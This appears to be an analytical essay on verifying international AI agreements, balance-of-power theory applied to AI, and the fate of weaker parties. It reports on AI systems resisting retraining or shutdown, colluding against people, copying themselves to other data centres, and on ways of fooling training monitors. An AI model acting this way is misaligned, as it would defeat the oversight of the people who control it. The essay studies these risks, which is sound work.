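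That policy is to control exports. The most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers can get under licence is the H200. Bessent described it as second-tier and said Chinese buyers had ordered few. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the rules again, including for chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers rent. Uranium controls need no equivalent rule, because enriched uranium can't be used remotely.

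Export controls may make a later treaty harder to verify by pushing China to make its own chips. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) quotes Donald Trump as saying that if America doesn't sell chips to China, "they'll make them themselves". Inspectors could follow nearly every advanced chip from a few factories in Taiwan and elsewhere. If China builds its own supply chain, they will also need access to Chinese factories, which Beijing would have to grant.

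### Finding hidden chips

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for AI agreements. They divide verification into three jobs: watching the chips at known sites, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding hidden chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

Koopmanschap and Barten rely partly on data from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, but they think about a million chips could remain unaccounted for. But Epoch AI had located the sites holding only 15% of the chips, though it looked only for the largest sites and used public sources.

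Satellites can find a site with the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Such a site draws around 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers that look odd on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and a whole installation with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four smaller ones. The test was small, and intelligence agencies may do better, but a government trying to hide a site could also make it much harder to find.

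Whether this is good enough depends on the limit that inspectors have to enforce. Four of the eight proposals would prohibit training runs above a fixed number of arithmetic operations, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. Suppose a hidden site has 10,000 chips and each does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a plausible rate for an H100.

| Limit on a training run | Time for the hidden site to reach it |
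|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 3 days |
| 10²⁵ operations | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ operations | 8 years |

Governments could therefore enforce a limit of 10²⁷ operations today even if inspectors missed sites of this size, but they could not enforce a limit of 10²⁴. However, Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result about every eight months. If that continued for four years, a model that now takes 10²⁷ operations would take a sixty-fourth as many, and a hidden site of this size could train it in about 45 days. To keep the same models out of reach, governments would have to keep lowering the limit, until even sites too small to find could exceed it.

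Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so a hidden stock stays dangerous almost indefinitely. Chips wear out, and newer ones outperform them within a few years. If inspectors tracked every new chip, the hidden ones would gradually matter less, which would work against the effect of better algorithms. Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking is feasible as long as so few factories can make the chips, and note that governments could halt production as a last resort. But they leave out the legal and political obstacles and don't examine how the United States and China would check each other.

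### Measuring what chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out whether anyone is using them for a forbidden training run. The chips' owner will want to protect its models and its customers' data, so researchers have been looking for signals that reveal what kind of work the chips are doing and little else.

Electric current is one such signal. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around a cable supplying one H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He then fitted a statistical model to the current during permitted activity, which meant answering users' requests or sitting idle. The model flagged anything that looked different, so inspectors using this method would not need to predict every way of cheating.

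The model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, typically within three seconds. Two earlier studies in 2026 had instead fitted their models to examples of training and of other work. Kimpson reports that those models were 97% and 98% accurate overall, but that detection fell as low as 43% against disguises they hadn't been fitted to.

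The weak point is the recording of permitted work. If the recording leaves out something the owner is allowed to do, the monitor raises constant alarms and inspectors will notice the mistake. If the owner secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to classify training as normal and then miss violations without any sign that it is failing. Inspectors would have to control the recording closely, much as the IAEA has to protect its own seals and cameras.

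Kimpson's result comes from a single chip running a very small model, and he did not test an owner who adjusts the disguise to beat the detector. His monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work, a rate that would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour at a site with 100,000 chips. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run keeps thousands of chips busy at once. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses this pattern and finds that an external power meter can detect training hidden among permitted work if the chips train in step with one another.

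Inspectors could also check chips at random, as they did with missiles. If 1% of the chips at a site are doing forbidden work, a random check of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). That chance is practically the same whether the site has 100,000 chips or a million. In this respect AI may be easier to inspect than nuclear weapons, provided inspectors know about all the chips and can recognise forbidden work.

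AI training may become harder to recognise. Developers now make heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Much of the computing goes into the attempts, which look very much like ordinary use.

Another idea is to record the data that passes through a site's network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway device that would capture this traffic so that both sides could check it later, though the design is only schematic so far. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues combine six layers of checks, including security features inside the chips, separate devices attached to them, and reports from whistleblowers, so that a cheat would have to defeat several unrelated methods. Nuclear verification came to work in roughly this way, with satellites, inspectors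 and exchanges of data each covering gaps in the others. Nobody has yet tried such a system on a working frontier data centre.

### Diplomacy in late 2026

New START expired in February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia with no agreed limit on their strategic nuclear weapons for the first time in decades. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, describe a reported informal understanding to do nothing drastic for six months. Russia offered to keep to the old warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same, but says it got no reply.

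The Trump administration wants China in any new nuclear arms treaty. The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) points out that China has little reason to accept a cap, because it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. The leaders of all three countries met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and announced no plans for arms-control talks.

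In September, Washington and Beijing agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with Trump's preferred term for AI, and to open a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. The next exchange was due by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Bessent said that month that the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Neither government appears to have published results from a formal session.

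The Shenzhen summit produced two further announcements. Trump said that he and Xi Jinping would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, without explaining what they would be. Bessent said the two had agreed that a human should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, but none of the written statements included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's official account is vaguer. The state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

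None of these arrangements between governments includes verification. The incident channel comes closest, because it would carry information that each side wants, but each government would decide what to report. It resembles the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, which helped them avoid misunderstandings but did not limit weapons.

The only outside check is in the White House accord that Trump and six technology firms signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Each firm promises to monitor its own models, have an internal team test its controls, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or require a single testing method.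 The accord could improve safety at the six firms, but it gives Beijing no way to check what American companies are building, and it doesn't cover Chinese companies.

The understanding on military AI would be especially hard to verify. An inspector can count the warheads on a missile, but the same drone can carry out strikes with or without a person approving each one, and its owner could change that setting after the inspection.

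## Would several AI powers balance one another?

Rivals that cannot verify a treaty may still restrain one another by matching each other's power. According to balance-of-power theory, states arm or form alliances to stop any one of them from dominating the rest. If AI powers reliably did the same, a world with several of them would tend to stay that way without anyone planning it. Modern European history gives the theory some support, but elsewhere one state has often ended up ruling the others.

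### Self-help

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known version of the theory in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He starts from the fact that no authority stands above states. A state under attack can't call the police, as a robbed shopkeeper can, so it can count only on itself. Each state therefore has to worry about any other that might become strong enough to conquer it. McCallion (2024), in *Grand Strategy*, describes the two usual responses. In internal balancing a state builds up its own strength, often by copying the leading state's weapons and methods, and in external balancing it looks for allies.

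In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, Waltz contrasts his view with that of Hans Morgenthau, who thought statesmen always want more power and treated it as an end in itself. Waltz sees power as a means, and thinks a state that wants only to survive will still balance. If he is right, an AI system with modest aims might do the same, provided it had to survive to achieve them.

States can also bandwagon, or join the stronger side. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, points out that scholars have mostly expected states to balance, while policymakers have long expected them to join whoever is winning. If the policymakers are right, Waltz's theory fails, because every success would bring the leading state more allies.

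### Two poles or several?

Waltz thought a world with two great powers was the most stable kind. Each knows who its main enemy is, and neither needs its allies enough to follow a reckless one into war. When China broke with the Soviet Union around 1960, the balance between Moscow and Washington hardly changed. With five great powers, each has to guess which of the others would fight, and on whose side.

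Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, argued that having several major powers makes a system more stable. They called a system stable if no state comes to dominate it, most of its members survive and no large-scale war breaks out. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs among *n* powers, so two powers form one pair and five form ten. With more pairs, a rival on one issue is more likely to be a partner on another. Each power also has less attention for any one rival, and Deutsch and Singer thought a quarrel needs a certain minimum of attention to grow into a war.

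But every pair of powers could also go to war. Suppose the risk of war is 1 when two powers have only each other to watch, and that powers in a larger system divide their attention equally among their rivals. The total risk then depends on how quickly the risk between two powers falls as they give each other less attention.

| Poles | Pairs | Attention for each rival | Total risk if a pair's risk is proportional to attention | Total risk if it depends on both sides' attention multiplied together |
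|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 10 | 25% | 2.5 | 0.63 |

Extra poles therefore make war less likely only if both states must contribute to a quarrel for it to start. Advanced AI could also invalidate Deutsch and Singer's argument about attention. Foreign ministries can't watch every state closely, but a state with enough compute could run as many AI analysts as it needed. If attention were no longer scarce, the risk of war in this example would be ten times higher with five poles than with two.

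The historical evidence on this dispute is thin. The political scientist Ted Hopf compared Europe between 1495 and 1521, when it had several great powers, with the years from 1521 to 1559, when it had two, the Habsburg and Ottoman empires. Wars were about equally frequent in both periods. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* reports his explanation that the relative ease of attacking and defending was the same in both. If he is right, the number of AI powers may matter less than whether AI makes it easier to attack than to defend.

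### Europe's record

European states defeated every bid to dominate the continent, from the Habsburgs in the sixteenth century to Louis XIV, Napoleon and, twice, Germany. Each attempt led to a major war, so a balance of power can survive without keeping the peace.

The Europeans also had help from outside. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) cites the historian Ludwig Dehio, who credited the survival of Europe's balance to new powers on its edges, above all Russia and the United States, which repeatedly intervened against the strongest state at the centre. AI competition is already global, so there is no outside power left to intervene. New firms or countries could still develop their own AI, but they would start well behind.

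After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia agreed to consult one another about disputes, and they admitted France in 1818. The five powers did not fight one another until the Crimean War, nearly four decades after Napoleon's defeat. When Belgium rebelled against Dutch rule in 1830, they held a conference in London and agreed on an independent, neutral Belgium, which removed a likely cause of war between France and the others.

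This arrangement, the Concert of Europe, only partly supports Waltz. Britain and Russia were stronger than the other three, and the powers did much more than build up arms and form alliances. Kaufman and his co-editors describe a rival explanation from the English School of scholars, who argue that Europe's balance lasted partly because its members believed in it. The Concert's founders had also just been through more than twenty years of war and feared another revolution, while today's AI powers have had no comparable experience.

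Alliances failed in opposite ways in 1914 and in the 1930s. Christensen and Snyder (1990) tried to explain why in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*. Waltz had said only that states in a multipolar world are prone to both kinds of failure. Christensen and Snyder added a variable, whether leaders believe attackers or defenders have the advantage.

In 1914 most generals believed in a quick offensive. Germany could not let Austria-Hungary lose a war, because Germany would then face Russia and France alone, and France could not let Germany beat Russia. Allies therefore followed one another into a war that began with a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. Christensen and Snyder call this chain-ganging, after prisoners shackled together at the ankle. E-International Relations adds that an aggressive state takes more risks when it knows its partner will have to join the fight.

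In the 1930s leaders remembered the trenches of the First World War and believed that defenders had the advantage. France fortified its border, Britain kept its army small, and each hoped that others would do most of the work of stopping Germany. In August 1939 the Soviet Union signed a pact with Hitler, and the two then divided Poland. Christensen and Snyder use the term "buck-passing" for leaving the fighting to others. In 1940 Germany beat France in six weeks, which showed how wrong the leaders had been about defence.

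This explanation fits both cases, but scholars based it partly on them. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* warns that scholars have used the First World War both to develop the theory that offensive advantages cause war and to test it.

If Christensen and Snyder are right, governments' beliefs about AI could do as much damage as AI itself. Governments that believe the first country to reach some breakthrough will win everything will feel unable to let an important ally fall, and might be drawn into a war over Taiwan, whose factories make most advanced chips. If governments instead believe that laggards can always catch up, each may leave it to others to restrain the leader.

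### How often balancing failed

Waltz claimed that dominance by one state, or hegemony, had led back to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate". Most of the evidence for this claim came from Europe after 1500. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) tested it on eight cases from other times and places, covering more than 2,000 years. The cases included Assyria, the Greek cities, Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas and early modern East Asia.

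The companion book, edited by Kaufman and colleagues, uses a demanding test for balancing. A state balances only if it acts to check the power that threatens to dominate the whole system. A state that joins that power against a troublesome neighbour is bandwagoning. The editors examined outcomes separately from whether states had tried to balance. The outcome in their cases was repeatedly hegemony.

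Eight cases that include several famous empires could exaggerate how often one state wins, so *Kaufman, et. al.: The Balance of Power in World History* (2008) also uses a larger dataset covering most of known international history. According to its notes, balancing played a role only about half of the time. History therefore doesn't very strongly favour either balance or domination by one state.

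Balancing failed most clearly in ancient China. In the fourth century BCE the state of Qin reorganised its land, taxes and army so that it could field far more men. Its six main rivals formed several alliances against it. Qin offered peace or territory to one ally at a time and bribed officials in the others, and the alliances collapsed. It conquered all six states between 230 and 221 BCE.

In other cases states balanced against the wrong power. *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* argues that when one of three great powers suddenly declines, the other two race to prey on it. One of its cases is the eastern Mediterranean, where a child inherited the throne of Egypt around 204 BCE and the kings of Macedon and the Seleucid empire both attacked Egyptian possessions. Rhodes and Pergamum, two smaller states, asked Rome for help. Within about a dozen years Rome had defeated both kings and become the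 strongest power in the Mediterranean.

Kaufman and colleagues give several reasons why balancing fails. Everyone benefits when someone stops a would-be conqueror, so each state is tempted to let others do it. States often can't tell which of several ambitious powers is the real danger. Copying the leading state's reforms hurts powerful people at home, who resist. And some empires govern what they conquer so well that each victory helps fund the next.

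Copying a leader is much easier in AI than it was for Qin's rivals, who would have had to reorganise their societies. An AI developer mainly needs chips, skilled people and ideas that tend to leak. Chinese models have trailed American ones by only about seven months on average, according to Epoch AI's figures. The ease of copying is probably the best reason to expect several AI powers to stay close in capability. But a leading power could also follow Qin's example by offering cheap chips or access to its models to countries that might otherwise combine against it.

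Few specialists still defend balance-of-power theory in its strongest form. *The Balance of Power in the Balance* (2009), a review of four books on the subject, finds strong evidence against treating equilibrium as the normal condition of international politics. *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, by the same author, adds that a weaker version may survive if it separates what states do from the outcome. States may well respond to a rising power, but nothing guarantees that they will succeed.

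### Why a declining power may attack

Balancing takes time, and a state that is falling behind may fight before it gets weaker. James Fearon explained why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), and Robert Powell developed the argument in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). War is destructive, so there should always be a deal that both sides prefer to fighting. But if one side will later have the power and the motive to break that deal, the two sides face a commitment problem.

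Suppose a declining state and a rising state dispute something that yields benefits every year and is worth 100 in total. Both value a given position next year at 90% of the same position today. The declining state has a 60% chance of winning a war now, and each side would lose 10 by fighting, whoever won. If they fight, the declining state can expect 60 − 10 = 50 and the rising state 40 − 10 = 30. Peace would leave another 20 for them to share.

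Let *R*₀ be what the rising state could expect from a war today, *R*₁ what it could expect from a war next year, *δ* the 90% discount and *C* the combined cost of war. Whatever the rising state promises now, next year it can insist on at least *R*₁. The declining state can therefore get no more than 100 − *δR*₁ from peace, while war now gives it 100 − *R*₀ − *C*. It fights when

*δR*₁ − *R*₀ > *C*.

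The left side is what the declining state loses by letting its rival grow stronger, and the right side is what peace saves.

| | Slow shift | Fast shift |
|---|---|---|
| Declining state's chance of winning next year | 57% | 30% |
| Rising state's expected gain from war next year (*R*₁) | 43 − 10 = 33 | 70 − 10 = 60 |
| Loss from waiting (0.9 × *R*₁ − 30) | −0.3 | 24 |
| What peace saves (*C*) | 20 | 20 |
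| Result | A deal is possible | The declining state attacks |

In the slow case, the declining state's chance falls by three percentage points a year and also reaches 30%, but only after ten years. During that time, the rising state can keep making concessions out of each year's benefits. In the fast case, the rising state cannot offer enough in one year to make up for what it will be able to demand in the next.

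German generals reasoned this way before 1914. Russia was due to finish a large rearmament programme in 1917, and Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, thought that if war had to come, it should come soon. The Soviet Union, however, declined very quickly between 1989 and 1991 and did not attack anyone to prevent it. Its nuclear weapons protected it from invasion, and a war with the United States would have done it far more harm than it could have prevented. Even a modest rise in the losses from war can make a deal possible again. If each side in the example lost 15 by fighting, the declining state would lose 24.5 by waiting, but peace would save the two sides 30 in total.

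*AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, describes two countries, one permanently behind the other in AI. The leader can race ahead or agree to stay roughly level, and the weaker country can wait or try to cripple the leader's AI. If AI improves gradually as developers spend more on it, the weaker country has little reason to attack. If AI improves abruptly and gives the leader a decisive advantage, the weaker country may prefer attacking to facing the consequences. Pruet and colleagues also note that a country feels less need to strike first if it believes it has time to respond.

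Their assumption that one country stays behind for good may exaggerate the danger. If the weaker country expects to catch up within a year, it gains much less by attacking. But the Soviet decline stayed peaceful because a war would have been so damaging, and AI might reduce that damage. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI bringing a century's progress in undersea sensors within a decade. Submarines that navies had expected to stay hidden for decades might become easy to find. The country that relied on them could then lose much of its ability to retaliate, which was its rival's main reason to avoid a war.

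A rival could also sabotage data centres, which is the threat behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. It would lose less by doing this than by invading, so a smaller shift in power would be enough to provoke sabotage. The leading power could reduce the danger by slowing down or by handing over something its rival would keep, such as chips or a copy of the leader's best model. A promise to share later would not help, because the rival could not enforce it.

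### When AI systems are the poles

Some people hope that advanced AI systems will check one another directly. If several companies build AI independently, each system could look for faults in the others and report any plot against people. Suppose three systems each have a 90% chance of reporting a plot. If they decide independently, the chance that none reports it is 0.1³, or 0.1%. If they are copies of one model and always act alike, the chance is 10%. Different models trained on much the same data would fall in between.

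In *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that people could keep AI systems from colluding by using many of them, giving them different abilities and roles, and leaving them little chance to build relationships. Competition also gives people a second opinion, because when two unrelated systems argue opposite sides of a question, each has some reason to expose the other's errors.

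Having more systems also makes it more likely that at least one is dangerous. If each of three systems has a 70% chance of being safe, there is a 97% chance that at least one is safe and a 66% chance that at least one isn't. Whether several systems are better than one depends on whether a safe AI can stop a dangerous one, which is again a question of attack and defence. A safe AI that has to guard every power station and water supply may have a harder job than an attacker who needs to hit only one.

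The opposing argument is that powerful AIs would have little reason to fight one another. If two AIs had conflicting aims, and one had a 60% chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of what they were fighting over, they could expect to get 48% and 32% of it on average. Both would do better to build a joint successor that gave 60% of its effort to the stronger AI's aims and 40% to the other's. Humans would get a share only if they had something to offer or could make a credible threat.

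States find such bargains hard to enforce, but AI systems might be able to inspect each other's code. Andrew Critch and other researchers have studied simple programs that can do this, including one that cooperates only if it can prove that its partner will cooperate too. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that two such programs will cooperate rather than wait for each other forever. If advanced AIs could do something similar, a rising AI could make a promise that its weaker rival could check, which would largely solve the commitment problem.

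The ability that would let AIs avoid war with one another would also let them conspire against people, so it is hard to hope for AIs that are both peaceful and reliably restrain one another. Both kinds of bargain are difficult for now, because today's models are enormous neural networks and nobody can prove how one will behave by reading its parameters. An AI would also have to show that the code it disclosed was the code it was running. But AIs can cooperate in cruder ways without such proofs, and researchers have already observed AI systems colluding in experiments.

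Humans might still be able to decide which of two well-matched AIs wins. If each AI has 45% of the total power and humans have 10%, any two of the three can defeat the third, so both AIs have a reason to seek human help. But the AIs may find it easier to agree with each other than with eight billion people who disagree among themselves. Even if humans chose the winning side, they would be left with one very powerful AI whose promises they couldn't enforce. Rhodes and Pergamum were in much the same position after Rome's victories.

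In *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, Waltz accepts that a theory no longer applies once the conditions it assumed have changed. Several conditions that helped keep states independent have no clear counterpart among AI systems.

A state's territory stays in one place, and an enemy has to cross and occupy it. An AI runs on chips that may belong to someone else, and if it had access to another data centre, it could move or copy itself there in hours. That could make it hard to destroy, but it could also quickly lose everything to whoever controls the chips.

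Conquest has often been difficult because conquered people resist. Kaufman and colleagues note that empires which absorb people with strong local loyalties tend to face frequent rebellions. An AI that seized a rival's data centre would have no population to subdue and could use the chips almost at once, so each victory would add to its strength. Empires grew most easily when conquest strengthened them in this way. Past empires also struggled to supervise distant governors, but an AI could avoid this problem by putting copies of itself in charge, if the copies stayed loyal.

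States also last long enough to recognise a threat and form alliances, but the median leader on Epoch AI's index held first place for about seven weeks before a newer model passed it. Its developer may then retire it, and the successor might not share its aims or keep its agreements. Today's AI systems also depend on people for electricity, repairs and new chips, so they are not yet poles in Waltz's sense. The firms that build them are not poles either, because they are subject to governments. As long as these conditions last, laws and owners will restrain AI systems more than rival systems do.

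### Does history tend towards one power?

In 1648 the Holy Roman Empire, which covered much of central Europe, contained about 300 more or less sovereign states. Seven countries now occupy most of that land. Some people who expect AI to produce a unipolar world see this consolidation as typical of history, and think it unlikely that hostile powers could keep improving their AI forever without one of them gaining a decisive lead.

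The example is weaker evidence than it seems. Much of the consolidation happened within a few years, when Napoleon's victories let him and the larger German states absorb the smaller ones. Elsewhere the number of states has risen. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, largely because colonial empires broke up. Kaufman and colleagues cite the argument that nationalism and the growing acceptance that nations should govern themselves drove this increase. The number of states is also a poor guide to the number of major powers. The United States became the only superpower in the 1990s, as the Soviet Union split into 15 countries.

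Confident predictions of a single winner have failed before. In 1951 Bertrand Russell wrote that, unless something quite unforeseen happened, the century would end with human extinction, a return to barbarism or a single world government. By 2000 none of the three had happened, and there were still several nuclear powers. Some people think Russell was only early. They argue that military technology changed less than he expected and that AI will speed up that change again.

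Deutsch and Singer preferred several poles to two, but they expected even a multipolar system to destroy itself eventually, only more slowly. If one power then dominates, its dominance may also end. Suppose that in each decade a balanced system has a chance *a* of falling under one power, and a dominated system has a chance *b* of breaking up. Over a very long period, the system is balanced for *b*/(*a* + *b*) of the time. If both chances are 10%, that is half the time, roughly what the historical record suggests.

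AI could change either number, but the argument for a lasting unipolar future depends mainly on *b*, the chance that a dominant power breaks up. If AI lowered *b* to 1% a decade while *a* stayed at 10%, the system would be in balance only 9% of the time. If a dominant power could never fall, the balance would eventually disappear for good, however small *a* was.

Past empires fell to invaders, rebels, and quarrels among heirs or generals. China's first emperor is supposed to have planned for his Qin dynasty to rule for ten thousand generations, but it lasted about 15 years. The revolt that brought it down began among conscripts on their way to guard the frontier. A ruler with loyal AI soldiers and constant surveillance might be much harder to overthrow, but would depend completely on the AI staying loyal.

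## What happens to weaker parties when stronger powers compete?

A balance between strong powers can last a long time without helping the people outside it. If several AI systems one day held most of the world's power, humans might find themselves in either of two positions that weaker parties have held before. They might be part of the balance, with enough to offer or threaten that the AIs had to deal with them, or they might only own things that the AIs divide among themselves.

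### Poland, Mexico and Africa

Eighteenth-century Poland was a large country with a weak government. Any member of its parliament could block a law, and foreign ambassadors paid members to do so, which kept the army small. When Russia began winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, Austria feared that Russia would take land near the Danube and grow too strong. Frederick II of Prussia proposed that Russia, Austria and Prussia all take land from Poland instead. In 1772 they took almost 30% of it, in shares meant to leave none of them much stronger than the others.

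In 1791 Poland adopted a constitution that would have given it a working government, and Russia invaded the next year. Russia and Prussia took more Polish land in 1793, and in 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria divided what was left. The three powers had kept the balance among themselves by partitioning Poland, which did not become independent again until 1918.

The Aztecs lost their empire because their enemies joined the Spanish. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, recounts that Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Many local peoples resented Aztec rule, and the city of Tlaxcala became Cortés's most important ally. In the final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, about 1,000 Spaniards fought alongside 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors. By defeating their old enemy, these allies removed the only nearby power that could have checked Spain.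 The Spanish later broke their treaties and took control of the whole region.

In the winter of 1884–85, 14 governments, none of them African, sent delegates to Berlin to discuss Africa. They agreed that a power claiming a new stretch of coast must notify the others and maintain some authority there. By 1914 Europeans ruled about nine-tenths of the continent. Their industrial weapons made this possible, and the Berlin rules lowered the risk that they would fight one another over territory.

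Another agreement, signed in Brussels in 1890, restricted the sale of modern firearms across most of Africa, partly to suppress the slave trade. It also made it harder for African rulers to buy weapons from one European power to resist another. Ethiopia's emperor, Menelik II, still obtained rifles from France, Russia and even Italy, and in 1896 he defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa. Rivalry between strong powers can therefore help a weaker one if one of them is willing to arm it.

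### Which states disappear

Almost half the states that existed in 1816 no longer exist, according to *State Death*, a book by the political scientist Tanisha Fazal. Fazal (2004) argues in "State Death in the International System" that buffer states, which lie between two rivals, are especially vulnerable because each rival fears that the other will take the buffer and grow stronger, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone.

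Suppose two rivals each have a strength of 50, and the buffer between them would add 10 to whoever took it.

| | B leaves the buffer alone | B seizes what it can |
|---|---|---|
| A leaves the buffer alone | A 50, B 50 | A 50, B 60 |
| A seizes what it can | A 60, B 50 | A 55, B 55 |

Each rival is stronger if it seizes land, whatever the other does, so they divide the buffer and end up equally strong. Both gain from the partition, whereas both countries in the AI race described earlier would have preferred mutual restraint. The buffer survives if it can make a conqueror lose more strength than it gains. If conquest used up 12 units of strength, seizing the whole buffer would leave a rival at 48, weaker than if it had left the buffer alone.

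Buffer states also survive in rare cases where something limits what their neighbours can or want to do. Siam, now Thailand, lay between British Burma and French Indochina. Britain and France both took land at its edges, but in 1896 they agreed to keep their armies out of its central river basin.

Fazal counts the deaths of states, but a state's people may survive it. Several Italian states disappeared around 1860 by joining a united Italy. Most Poles kept farming after Poland disappeared in 1795, and their new rulers taxed and conscripted them. But being useful to a ruler did not guarantee decent treatment. In the Congo, agents of Leopold II of Belgium forced villagers to collect rubber, and millions of people died from violence, hunger and disease. An AI that needed human labour might treat people as Leopold did, and one that didn't need it would have less reason to keep them alive.

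Violent conquest of whole states has been very rare since 1945. Fazal credits a norm against conquest that the United States supported, and small countries such as Luxembourg and Singapore have benefited from it. When Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, an American-led coalition drove it out. In her essay *The Return of Conquest?*, Fazal describes Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as the most threatening test of the norm since the Second World War. She had warned in *State Death* that conquest could become common again if American power or preferences changed.

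Nuclear weapons spread and trade grew in the same period, so it is hard to say how much of the change the norm explains. In Kuwait, at least, the norm worked because countries stronger than the conqueror chose to enforce it, and Kuwait's oil gave them an extra reason. If AIs become the strongest powers, they will need their own reasons to protect humans.

### Would AIs respect human property?

Retired people usually can't defend their savings by force, yet younger people rarely take their money. In *Prefer Law to Values*, Robin Hanson compares a future with vastly more capable robots to a country where one might retire. A retiree would care much more about whether the inhabitants respect property than whether they share his values. Hanson thinks that if robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they apply to people, human savings could buy a comfortable place in their world.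 In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he adds that enforcing contracts between generations is easier and safer than trying to prove that all future AIs will have good values.

In *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, Katja Grace writes that she had expected law to protect people only while AI was about as weak as they are, but has partly changed her mind. A lone AI dealing with one person would take his property if it gained more than it lost, counting the loss of whatever he might have produced. In a large group, though, law works as everyone's promise to side with whoever is under attack.

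Grace gives two reasons why AIs might keep such a promise even without sympathy for people. Plotters need a majority, and anyone they approach may report them. A successful robbery also makes the next one easier, so many of the robbers would worry about becoming victims later.

The first reason depends on how many AIs there are. Suppose ten equally strong AIs hold nearly all the power, a plot needs six of them, and each AI that hears of it has a 30% chance of reporting it. The first plotter has to recruit five others, and the chance that none of them reports it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. If there are three AIs and the plot needs two, the plotter has to recruit only one other, and the chance is 70%. A world with three or four leading developers would be closer to the three-AI case if all the AIs from each developer acted together.

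The second reason fails if there is an obvious line between the victims and everyone else. The governments at Berlin could divide Africa without fearing that someone would divide Europe next. Similarly, the Cherokee had farms, a written constitution and treaties with the United States, but they lost their land while white settlers' property remained about as secure as before. Georgia barred the Cherokee from testifying against white people in court. The US Supreme Court ruled in their favour in 1832, but federal troops expelled about 16,000 of them in 1838, and perhaps 4,000 died.

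Grace therefore advises blurring the line between humans and AIs. She would like to see a great variety of AIs, mixtures of human and machine, plenty of trade and friendship between them, and one legal system for all. She also admits that people may obey the law partly out of compassion and conformity, which AIs might have less of.

AI Impacts asks whether people could keep their investments while faster minds lived through aeons, and suggests studying past expropriations. If AIs thought 1,000 times faster than people, a 30-year retirement would last 30,000 years for them. If the risk of expropriation were 1% per century of AI time, a retiree would have only about a 5% chance of keeping his savings throughout (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). With the same risk per calendar century, the chance would be about 99.7%.

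The other problem is that weaker parties could be priced out of things they need. Hanson's *Seek Peace, Not Values* considers the fear that other people's richer descendants will outbid one's own for scarce things such as land with a sea view. The same could happen with farmland or electricity, which people can't do without, so humans could become too poor to live on what they own even if they kept all of it.

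### Rights that make trade worthwhile

People could also try to give AIs more to gain from cooperating. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that current law pushes humans and AIs towards conflict. They say that an AI is its developer's property, and that the developer will want to replace or retrain it if their goals differ. The AI therefore has a reason to resist, and humans have a reason to stop it first. Threatening to punish the AI would do little to deter it, because it already expects someone to switch it off.

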